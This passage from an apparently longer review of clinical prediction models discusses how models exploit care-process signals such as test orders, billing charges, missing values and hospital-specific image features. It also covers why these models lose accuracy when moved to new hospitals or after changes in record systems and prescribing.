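A 4 a.m. test may mean that a doctor was newly worried, or it may be a routine test on someone already in hospital, in which case it shows little more than that the patient was an inpatient. Adjusting for whether the patient was in a ward, a clinic or the emergency department explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour of the test and survival. Some blood values also rise and fall naturally over the day, so part of the remaining association could be biological.

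### Predicting outcomes from the hospital bill

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how well a model could predict outcomes without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. Their data covered 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The main source was the list of charges a hospital uses to prepare its bills. For a heart attack patient, the list might include a chest X-ray, aspirin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. It would show that someone had ordered the troponin tests, but not the results.

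The researchers built three sets of models. The first used only age, sex, race, marital status and type of insurance. The second added facts known at admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. The third also used every charge up to the end of the first calendar day, which a neural network processed as a sequence. The researchers compared the third set's AUROCs with those Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018 for a model using full records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

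| Outcome | AUROC, charges model | AUROC, full records | Pairs ranked wrongly, charges model | Pairs ranked wrongly, full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11% | 5% |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18% | 14% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29% | 23% |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model's performance as close to the benchmark. The gap looks larger in the last two columns, which show one minus the AUROC. For deaths, the charges model ranked a patient who survived above one who died more than twice as often as the benchmark did.

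The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the two models were tested on different patients and an AUROC depends on how much the patients differ from one another, as the sepsis results showed. The charges model had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., whereas the benchmark always had 24 hours. It also had no reliable order of events within the day, and a single version had to serve all 973 hospitals, while Rajkomar's team had tuned theirs to each of two. But the charges data covered about 200 times as many stays.

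Even identical scores would not prove that the full-record model relied on doctors' actions. Low blood pressure and a prescription for the drug that raises it carry much of the same information, so one model could use the measurement, the other could use the prescription, and both could perform equally well. Researchers could learn more by training three models on the same patients, one with only actions, one with only measurements, and one with both. This comparison would still not isolate doctors' judgment, because that judgment also influences what staff measure. Yang and colleagues warn that neither ranking the inputs by importance nor removing one of them can establish how much that judgment contributed.

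Charges are also not a pure record of judgment. The paper calls its data "clinician-initiated" and defines that term to exclude routine orders, but acknowledges that nobody can tell which individual charges came from expertise and which from routine. It also reports that basic facts about the patient and the admission were enough to achieve most of the benchmark's performance. The 0.89 for deaths therefore partly reflects factors such as age and emergency admission, which require no special insight from a doctor.

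The study shows that a model can reach a high AUROC without any measurements of the patient's body. A high AUROC alone is therefore not evidence that a model has detected something in the patient that the staff missed. The researchers propose their figures as a minimum that other models should exceed before anyone claims those models can guide decisions about individuals. A hospital could set a fairer minimum by training a charges-only model on its own patients, which would avoid comparing different populations.

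Another of their results suggests that the meaning of a test order depends on the diagnosis. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the model trained on all patients. A test that is routine after a heart attack may be a sign of serious concern in someone with a broken leg, and a general model has to distinguish these cases. This explanation is plausible, but a specialised model might also do better for reasons unrelated to doctors' behaviour.

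### When a missing value is informative

A test that nobody orders leaves an empty cell in the data. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) use "informative presence" for cases where the presence or absence of a value carries information about the patient's health, and "informative observation" for cases where the frequency or timing of measurements does. They distinguish these cases from ordinary missing data because nobody had planned to collect the value.

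A doctor may skip a lactate test because the result is likely to be normal, as Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) note in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a family doctor who doesn't check a patient's cholesterol because the risk of heart disease seems low. Patients without a cholesterol result may then have a better outlook than even those with a good result.

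A simulation in the same paper shows how strong this effect can be. Groenwold generated 20,000 artificial patients whose outcome depended on two factors, only the first of which could appear in the record. High values of either factor made a doctor more likely to measure the first, and about half the patients went unmeasured. The C-statistic was 0.663 for a model with the first factor recorded for everyone, and 0.699 for a model with half of those values missing and a column showing which were missing.

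Losing half the measurements improved the predictions because the decision to measure contained information about the unrecorded factor. The drug at hospital A was useful for the same reason. The advantage lasts only while doctors keep the same reasons for measuring. When values went missing at random in the new patients, the C-statistic fell to 0.541.

Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* that people with poor access to care may have sparser records. Their cholesterol values may be missing because they rarely see a doctor, not because a doctor thought they were healthy. If most of the missing values in the training data belong to healthy people, the model could underestimate the risk of people who didn't get care.

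Excluding patients with incomplete records introduces its own bias, because sicker patients have more data and are therefore more likely to be kept. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, grouping them by the anaesthetists' standard grades of health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

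### Indicators, counts and intervals

Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on methods that let a prediction model use such patterns. In 24 of them, the method was to add predictors that describe the measuring. The simplest is a missingness indicator, a column that holds 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. In a logistic regression, the formula becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR

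Here p is the risk of the outcome, X is the test result, Z is a predictor that is always recorded, and R is the indicator. When the result is missing, developers still have to give X a value, and they often use the average. The score of a patient with no result then differs by γ from that of an otherwise identical patient with an average result. If γ is −0.7, for example, the patient with no result has about half the odds of the outcome.

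An indicator for each test records only whether staff did the test, and adding these indicators can double the number of predictors. A count, such as the number of bilirubin tests in the first 24 hours of intensive care, also records how often they did it. The time between tests can distinguish ten tests spread over a day from ten in the last two hours. Some models also reduce the influence of an old result by moving it gradually towards the average until staff repeat the test.

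A more elaborate method is to fit a separate model for each combination of missing values, which avoids filling any in. However, 15 tests that may each be missing produce 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, most of which will have few patients. Other methods estimate a hidden state of health that affects both the outcome and how often staff take measurements. The extra complexity may not be worthwhile, because the review cites two comparisons in which joint models of repeated measurements and the outcome predicted little better than simple summaries of the measurements.

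Recent studies disagree about how much missing indicators help. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) found no overall benefit in simulated data on falls among older adults. But the procedure for filling in missing yes-or-no values got 45% to 60% of them wrong, which may have affected the result. The paper leaves a simulation that controls how informative the missing values are to future work.

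Digitale and colleagues compared six ways of handling missing values in data on 886 children on ventilators in San Francisco. Carrying the last result forward generally did better than the other ways of filling gaps. Decision trees that accept missing values directly also performed reasonably well, and both methods need very little computing. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and is standard in research on causes, had no clear advantage for prediction.

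The team also tried to avoid predicting a decision that staff had already made. Their model estimated whether a child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later, because closer to the time, the doctors' actions would show that they planned to remove the tube.

*Addressing Missingness in Predictive Models That Use Electronic Health Record Data* (Lin, Groenwold and colleagues, 2025) found that guidelines for prediction models offer few recommendations about missing data. *Maternal early warning scores shown to be methodologically weak* (2025) recommends using missingness indicators with caution and handling missing values during validation the same way the hospital will handle them in practice.

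According to Hong and colleagues, QRISK3's developers filled in missing values using multiple imputation, which drew on each patient's known outcome. The finished calculator can't do that for a patient whose future is unknown, so it uses the average for people of the same age and sex. A validation study that used multiple imputation would not show how well the calculator works with those averages.

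### Planning beds and advising doctors

Agniel and colleagues see care-process data as a valuable summary of skilled judgment. A test ordered at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, little of which is recorded elsewhere. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that a model may only be "looking over" the doctor's shoulder and returning a suspicion the doctor already has. Both can be right about the same model because its value depends on what the user already knows, as with the sepsis alarm.

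A hospital's bed planners usually don't know what each doctor thinks. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that emails admission forecasts to the planners at a London teaching hospital four times a day. The system first estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission, using one of 12 models depending on how long ago the patient arrived. The number of consultations with inpatient specialists was an important predictor in all 12 models. The number of measurements and requests for certain blood tests were also important for patients who had been there longer.

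The system then combines these probabilities into a forecast for the whole department. If ten patients each have an independent 30% chance of admission, the expected number of admissions is three, and five beds will be enough about 95% of the time. The system also allows for how long admissions usually take and for patients who have yet to arrive.

Over 97 days, its eight-hour forecasts at 4 p.m. were wrong by 4.0 admissions on average. The usual method, a six-week rolling average for each day of the week, was wrong by 6.5. That average ignores who is in the department, so it's fairly easy to beat. The models also used age, triage scores and test results, so the improvement wasn't due to care-process data alone. For models built on data from the pandemic, the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 4.2 against 4.9 for the rolling average.

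Knowing that a specialist was consulted helps a planner forecast admissions without asking about every patient, though it adds nothing for the emergency doctor, who probably requested the consultation. Doctors decide whether to admit a patient, so signs of what they intend are the right inputs for the forecast. Errors about individual patients partly cancel out in the total number of forecast admissions, and no patient's treatment depends directly on a single estimate.

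*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) describes CONCERN, a system that searches nurses' records for signs that they are worried about a patient and makes that worry visible to the whole team. Nurses often write their concerns in comments that other staff rarely read, although evidence suggests that a nurse's concern is reason enough to act before vital signs change. The paper was published before the clinical trial of whether CONCERN helps patients.

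Researchers can also use care-process data. Insurance databases often show that a patient had a test but not the result. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers could identify results that were probably abnormal by checking whether certain tests were soon repeated. They could then estimate how ill a group of patients was, where an occasional mistake about one person matters less.

Using a model that relies on test orders is hardest to justify when it advises the doctor who placed the order. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still report a high risk. The doctor might then order more tests to find the cause, even though the score reflects only the doctor's earlier suspicion. A developer offering such advice needs to show that the model works before the order is placed.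 The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm did not work that early.

The same paper suggests that doctors could benefit from comparing a model of their own behaviour with one that uses only measurements. Suppose a patient has a scan for a blood clot in the lungs. If the doctor's later actions imply a low risk but a model based on the scan estimates a high one, either the doctor has missed something or the scan model is wrong, so someone should look at the scan again.

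## Hospital-specific signals in models moved to a new hospital

Agniel and colleagues warned that a model built on the timing of blood tests might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), Lasko, Strobl and Stead trace the failure of models at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. His model was for congenital heart disease, and it did not work on patients from elsewhere.

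An X-ray image can reveal which hospital took it, on which machine, and for what kind of patient, even though none of these is listed as an input to the model. When a model is built on records, its developer can at least see that the hour of a test is one of the inputs.

### Recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel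 to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so the drop at Indiana does not show a large loss of skill. The combined figure is higher because it also includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals. If we pair each test image that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't, about 73% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

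Zech's team found that ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUROC of 0.861. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked the images within each hospital as well as the network did, would have an AUROC of about 0.93. Recognising the hospital is therefore enough to explain the high combined AUROC, and the network may have read the Indiana images about as well as the others.

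A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

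Another network classified 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from ward or emergency patients without an error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. A model used only at its original hospital can therefore also depend on such signals.

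The team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients to test whether unequal pneumonia rates at two hospitals lead a network to use the hospital as a predictor. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the whole set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at those two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
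|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it did better at the training hospitals and worse at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, each uncertain by about 0.09 either way, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. But all four networks trained with unequal rates did worse there than the one trained with equal rates.

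The hospitals also defined the outcome differently. At Mount Sinai, an image was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. Part of the 34.2% therefore reflects how Mount Sinai's reports were converted into labels rather than how ill its patients were.

A signal can also transfer well and still be of little use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that detects the tube could be accurate at many hospitals but miss emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists similar cases, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. Like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis alarm, these marks appear only after a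 clinician suspects a problem.

### Hip fractures and the route through care

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined what information one model used within the Mount Sinai system, without moving it to a new hospital. Of 23,557 hip X-rays there, 3% had a reported fracture. The researchers also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

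The images alone predicted all 19 of these facts better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the X-ray was a priority order, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. Without the image, the process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

The researchers then compared the 207 test images that showed fractures with about 200 that did not, choosing the comparison images in four ways. When they chose these at random, the image model's AUROC was 0.77. Matching the patients on age and sex hardly changed it (0.76), but matching on all five patient facts lowered it to 0.67. Also matching on the process variables lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing.

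A model that detected broken bone should still detect it when the patients with and without fractures have had similar falls and been scanned on the same machines. This model evidently depended on other signals, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, which are proxies for a doctor's suspicion of a fracture. A developer who checked only for age and sex would have missed this dependence.

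A hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues built in Adelaide did not behave this way. When Badgeley's team repeated the test on it, its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model first located the hip joint, then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers, using a network trained on everyday photographs. It was also trained on only 572 fractures. Thin fracture lines might have been lost in this processing, so the Mount Sinai result may show what a model uses when it cannot detect the fracture. However, the Adelaide test was less strict because Badgeley's team had fewer variables for matching patients.

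Hidden signals can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. If the model's score already reflects a recent fall, a doctor who raises the estimate because the patient fell counts the fall again. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

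### Blood pressure in intensive care

Models built on patient records are still rarely tested in new hospitals. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, cite a review of 572 intensive-care prediction studies, only 84 of which tested a model at geographically separate hospitals. Their own model used vital signs, laboratory results and other records to estimate a patient's average blood pressure during an intensive-care stay. They built it on MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, and tested it on eICU, which covers many American hospitals.

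They measured performance with R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a patient's blood pressure, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average among the patients tested. R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average for everybody, and negative if the model does worse than that average. For systolic pressure, R-squared fell from 0.248 in the Boston data to −0.024 in eICU, and the typical error rose from 14.8 to 18.7 mmHg.

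A second model, built only from inputs that both databases held, also failed in eICU. Azam and Singh built it because six of the first model's 22 inputs were unavailable in eICU and had been filled with the Boston medians, which could have caused the first failure. The second model used the other 16 inputs, including age, sex, heart rate, temperature and several blood tests. Its R-squared was 0.214 in Boston and −0.115 in eICU. Azam and Singh conclude that even basic measurements of the body relate to blood pressure in ways specific to an institution.

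Their figures do not establish this. In eICU, the second model had a lower R-squared than the first but also a smaller typical error, 17.3 mmHg instead of 18.7. This is impossible if both models were tested on the same patients, because the smaller error would then give a higher R-squared. The reported values imply that blood pressure had a standard deviation of about 18.5 mmHg in the first test and 16.4 in the second. Either the two models were tested on different patients or one of the numbers is wrong.

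The researchers extracted 5,000 eICU patients but used only the 1,060 with complete data, who may not resemble the rest. For Boston, the paper gives 7,167 as the size of both the training set and the whole final group, so it is unclear how many patients the 0.248 is based on.

This is one of the few recent external validations that tests groups of predictors separately, but it gives little evidence that proxies caused the model's poor performance in eICU. If the drug inputs had been misleading there, removing them should have improved the result, but the R-squared fell from −0.024 to −0.076. Removing the laboratory values instead of the drugs lowered it to −0.049. The drug test is also hard to interpret. The paper reports excluding all six drug classes it describes from the 22-input model because eICU lacked them, so it is unclear what the drug-free version removed.

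A difference in averages can also make R-squared negative. If a model ranked the eICU patients perfectly but predicted values 19 mmHg too high for every one, its R-squared would still be below zero. Adjusting the predictions to the new hospitals' average would correct this. Azam and Singh tried recalibration and reached an R-squared of 0.024, but they report fitting the correction on Boston patients, so the correction could not have accounted for the eICU average.

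Care-process data may have contributed to the first model's failure. The number of vital-sign recordings per day differed greatly between the databases, which could easily distort a model's predictions. But the second model also failed, and this number was not among its 16 inputs. Differences in the patients, the monitoring equipment or the blood pressure that staff aimed for could also have contributed. The study is good evidence that a modest model can become useless in other hospitals, but it doesn't show why.

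### Medical histories and heart tracings

If records depend on local habits, a direct measurement of the body might transfer better. Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, tested this on emergency patients. The models predicted whether a patient would have a troponin level of at least 0.04 ng/mL, a sign of heart damage, within seven days. One kind used 2,372 yes-or-no columns for the diagnoses and drugs in the patient's record over the past year. The other used the raw electrocardiogram from the start of the visit.

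The researchers trained each kind of model twice, once on 7,000 patients with more than eight visits in the past year and once on 7,000 with eight or fewer. They tested all four models on new patients from both groups. When tested on frequent visitors, the history model trained on infrequent visitors did significantly worse than the one trained on frequent visitors. The two history models differed little when tested on infrequent visitors. The electrocardiogram models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on.

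Miller and colleagues propose two tests to find the source of such a gap. The first, covariate stability, compares the model's predicted risks between the two populations among patients with the same outcome. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. The second, predictive stability, compares how often the outcome occurred in each population among patients with the same predicted risk. The first test concerns discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it, and the second concerns calibration.

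The history models were much less stable on the first test. Two patients with the same troponin result could get different predicted risks because one had seen doctors more often and had more codes on record. On the second test, both kinds of model were off by about 0.05 to 0.08 on average, and the electrocardiogram models were slightly less stable. The researchers consider these differences small, but an error of five to eight percentage points could matter to a doctor who relies on the estimate, since only 12% of the infrequent visitors and about 20% of the frequent ones had a raised troponin.

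The study design favoured the electrocardiogram because the researchers separated the two populations by number of visits, which also affects how many diagnoses and drugs a record contains. Both populations attended the same network of hospitals, so the study did not test whether a model trained on one hospital's electrocardiograph machines works on another's. The study is good evidence that a medical history partly measures contact with doctors, but weaker evidence that electrocardiogram models transfer between hospitals. The X-ray studies show that an image of the body can also contain a great deal of information about the hospital.

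### Why a model fails at a new hospital

Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of failure into mistakes that researchers can avoid and differences inherent in clinical data. The avoidable mistakes include leakage of future information and overfitting, in which a model relies on chance patterns in its training data. Another is applying a model to the wrong question. Lasko and colleagues interpret the asthma case this way because the model predicted survival in hospital, not at home.

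Four other causes are harder to tell apart: different patients, a different outcome definition, different measurement, and a changed relationship between a proxy and the condition it stands for. Their effects on the AUROC and calibration can partly distinguish them.

A different mix of patients can lower the AUROC even if every prediction is correct, because similar patients are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing the models on patients who were more alike.

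*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that whether a model stays calibrated at a new hospital depends on whether its predictors are causes or effects of the outcome. Calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs among patients with given predictors. In a model of future heart attacks, predictors such as age and diabetes are causes. If a new clinic has older patients but age has the same effect there, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, though its AUROC changes. The AUROC depends on how the predictors are distributed among patients with a given outcome. In diagnosis, the predictors are often effects of the disease, such as symptoms. If a new hospital sees more of the disease but it produces the same symptoms, the AUROC stays the same and the calibration changes.

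A proxy predictor fits neither pattern, because a third factor affects both the predictor and the outcome. Van Amsterdam gives the example of yellow fingers and lung cancer, which both result from smoking. If the share of smokers changes, both the AUROC and the calibration may change.

The change may be small, however. Suppose a third hospital prescribes the inert drug exactly as hospital A does, but 40% of its patients have the unrecorded condition instead of 20%. The AUROC would be 0.68 instead of 0.67. Patients who take the drug would have a risk of 27.9%, compared with a predicted 25%, and those who don't would have a risk of 8.1%, compared with a predicted 6.25%. In this example, changing the share of patients with the condition harms the model's predictions much less than changing who gets the drug, which left the model no better than guessing at hospital B.

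Van Amsterdam checked part of the theory on 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models. As expected, the variance in AUROC was about eight times as large for models that predict the future as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no measure of calibration.

Differences in measurement produce other patterns. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated single-predictor models moved to a hospital that measured the predictor differently. In one set of simulations where the new hospital measured less precisely, the average AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the calibration slope was 0.38, meaning the predictions were far too extreme. More precise measurement raised the AUROC but gave a slope of about 3, so the predictions were too cautious. If the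 new hospital's instrument read a little higher for everyone, the average predicted risk was wrong but the AUROC did not change.

Drug histories can be measured differently too. Van Calster and colleagues report that among 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians. The clinicians who reported more use had asked about it more thoroughly, and they also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

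A changed link between a proxy and its condition affects a model's performance in the same way as imprecise measurement. A prescription serves as a rough measure of the condition, and it becomes rougher if doctors prescribe less selectively. The AUROC then falls and the calibration slope drops below 1, as at hospital B. These two numbers therefore can't show whether the new hospital has a worse instrument or different prescribing habits, so someone has to examine the predictor itself.

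| Difference at the new hospital | AUROC | Calibration | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More similar patients, predictors are causes | Lower | Stable | Compare the spread of predicted risks |
| More disease, predictors are its effects | Stable | Average risk too low | Adjust for the local disease rate |
| Different definition of the outcome | Higher or lower | Average risk often wrong | Apply both definitions to the same patients |
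| Less precise measurement | Lower | Slope below 1 | Measure the same patients both ways |
| Instrument reads higher for everyone | Unchanged | Average risk wrong | Measure the same patients both ways |
| Weaker link between proxy and condition | Lower | Slope below 1 | Compare the proxy with patients' charts |

These patterns apply when only one thing has changed, which is rarely the case. The hospitals in the chest X-ray study differed in their patients, machines and labels, and no single row of the table explains the range of calibration slopes, from 0.05 to 10.4.

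One calculation can separate the effect of different patients from the other effects. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes the model-based C-statistic, which is the AUROC expected at the new hospital if all the predicted risks were correct. Researchers use each new patient's predicted risk to generate an artificial outcome, calculate the AUROC, and repeat this many times. If the real AUROC is lower than expected, the predictors no longer have the same relationship with the outcome. At hospital B, for example, the expected AUROC would be 0.67 and the real one is 0.5.

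This comparison can also reveal a problem even when the AUROC is unchanged. In one of Nieboer's simulations, the AUROC was 0.92 in both the old and the new population. The new patients differed more from one another, so the AUROC should have risen to 0.96, but it stayed the same because the predictor had become weaker.

Once researchers know what has changed, they may be able to repair the model. Lasko and colleagues describe a system that used retinal scans to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. One part of the system mapped the tissue layers in each scan, and another used the map to make the decision. Retraining only the first part on the new scanner's images reduced the error rate to 3%.

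### Why success at one hospital doesn't guarantee the next

De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, show how much a model's measured performance can depend on where it is tested. Their model predicts recovery after a burst aneurysm in the brain, and they fitted and tested it with data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and registries. They left out each source in turn, fitted the model to the other 13, and tested it on the one left out. The C-statistic averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across sources. The calibration slope was 0.10 for one source and 1.31 for another. A team that tested the model on only one source could have concluded that it was excellent or that it was worthless, depending on the source.

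They attribute the 0.52 to a different mix of patients, but their own expected C-statistic for that source was 0.78, about the same as in the original data, so the mix should not have lowered the C-statistic. By Nieboer's reasoning, the predictors or the outcome must have meant something different there, or staff must have measured them differently.

The performance of a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 varied in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues report that its C-statistic averaged 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new group, the C-statistic could be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths could be between 0.23 and 1.89. Different health systems also needed very different alert thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model.

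Good results at a second hospital may only mean that it resembles the first. Van Amsterdam points out that if both the AUROC and the calibration stay the same, the two settings probably do not differ in any way that affects the model. A result is more reassuring if one changes as the theory predicts and the other stays stable. Hospital A's model would pass a test at any hospital that has similar patients and prescribes the drug in the same way, but would still fail at hospital B.

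## Models overtaken by changes in records and prescribing

Hospital A's model could also fail at hospital A if doctors there began to prescribe the drug as doctors at hospital B do. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in both space and time, so the same hospital a few years later can count as a new site. Testing a model on held-out patients from the same years will not reveal this failure.

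### A new record system in Boston

The public version of MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so researchers who use it cannot train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true years under a special agreement. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 first stays in intensive care, from 2001 to 2012, to predict whether the patient would die there. A second set of models predicted stays of more than three days.

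The inputs were a few demographic facts and 181 laboratory results and vital signs. For each measurement, the models received the latest value, whether staff had taken it in that hour, and the time since staff last took it. The models could therefore use data about the care process as well as the measured values.

In 2008 the hospital changed its record software, and the new system stored measurements under new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes received no heart rate for a patient in the new system, even if nurses had recorded it every hour.

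For each year from 2003, the researchers trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. With the raw items, the AUROC of a random forest predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. The team then used clinical knowledge to combine the 181 items into 68 concepts. The two codes for heart rate became one column, as did glucose measurements from finger-pricks, serum and whole blood. This reduced the largest fall to 0.06. The other models also did better at predicting deaths:

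| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

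For long stays, grouping reduced the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

The link between heart rate and death presumably did not change when the hospital changed its software. Most of the loss in performance came from columns that no longer contained data, so the study is better evidence that models depend on how records are formatted than that proxies lose their meaning. The smaller drops that remained after grouping could reflect changes in care, different patients or chance.

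Most models did not recover quickly when retrained each year on the raw items, probably because patients with the old codes still dominated the training data. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of data from the new system. Automatic ways of combining the items were less reliable than grouping them by hand. Matching items by the words in their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

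The usual test, which randomly mixes data from all years, would have hidden much of this. When Nestor's team tested the random forest that way, its AUROC on the raw items was 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when it was tested on later years. With grouped items, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

### How well a prescription identifies a disease

A drug can keep the same code while its link to a disease changes. In *Validity of Using Prescription Medications to Classify Disease*, Schnier, Busby and colleagues (2026) found that this link also varies greatly from drug to drug. They sampled 25,000 patients of UK general practices for each year from 2004 to 2020, 425,000 in total, and examined three years of each patient's records. They treated one relevant prescription as a sign of the disease and a diagnosis or similar code as proof of it.

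Sensitivity is the share of patients with the diagnosis who had a relevant prescription. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a relevant prescription who had the diagnosis.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, all types | About 70% | 94% |
| Dementia | 41% | 85% |
| Asthma | Above 90% | 48% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 93% | 21% |
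| Epilepsy | Above 90% | 13% |
| Heart failure | Above 90% | 8% |

The diabetes figure is estimated from the study's prevalence data. Heart failure drugs have such a low predictive value because they also treat other conditions, and doctors may prescribe them preventively. Counting everyone who took one as having heart failure would give a prevalence 11 times that based on diagnoses. By contrast, most people who take dementia drugs have a dementia diagnosis, but most people with the diagnosis don't take them.

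The predictive value also depends on how common the disease is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

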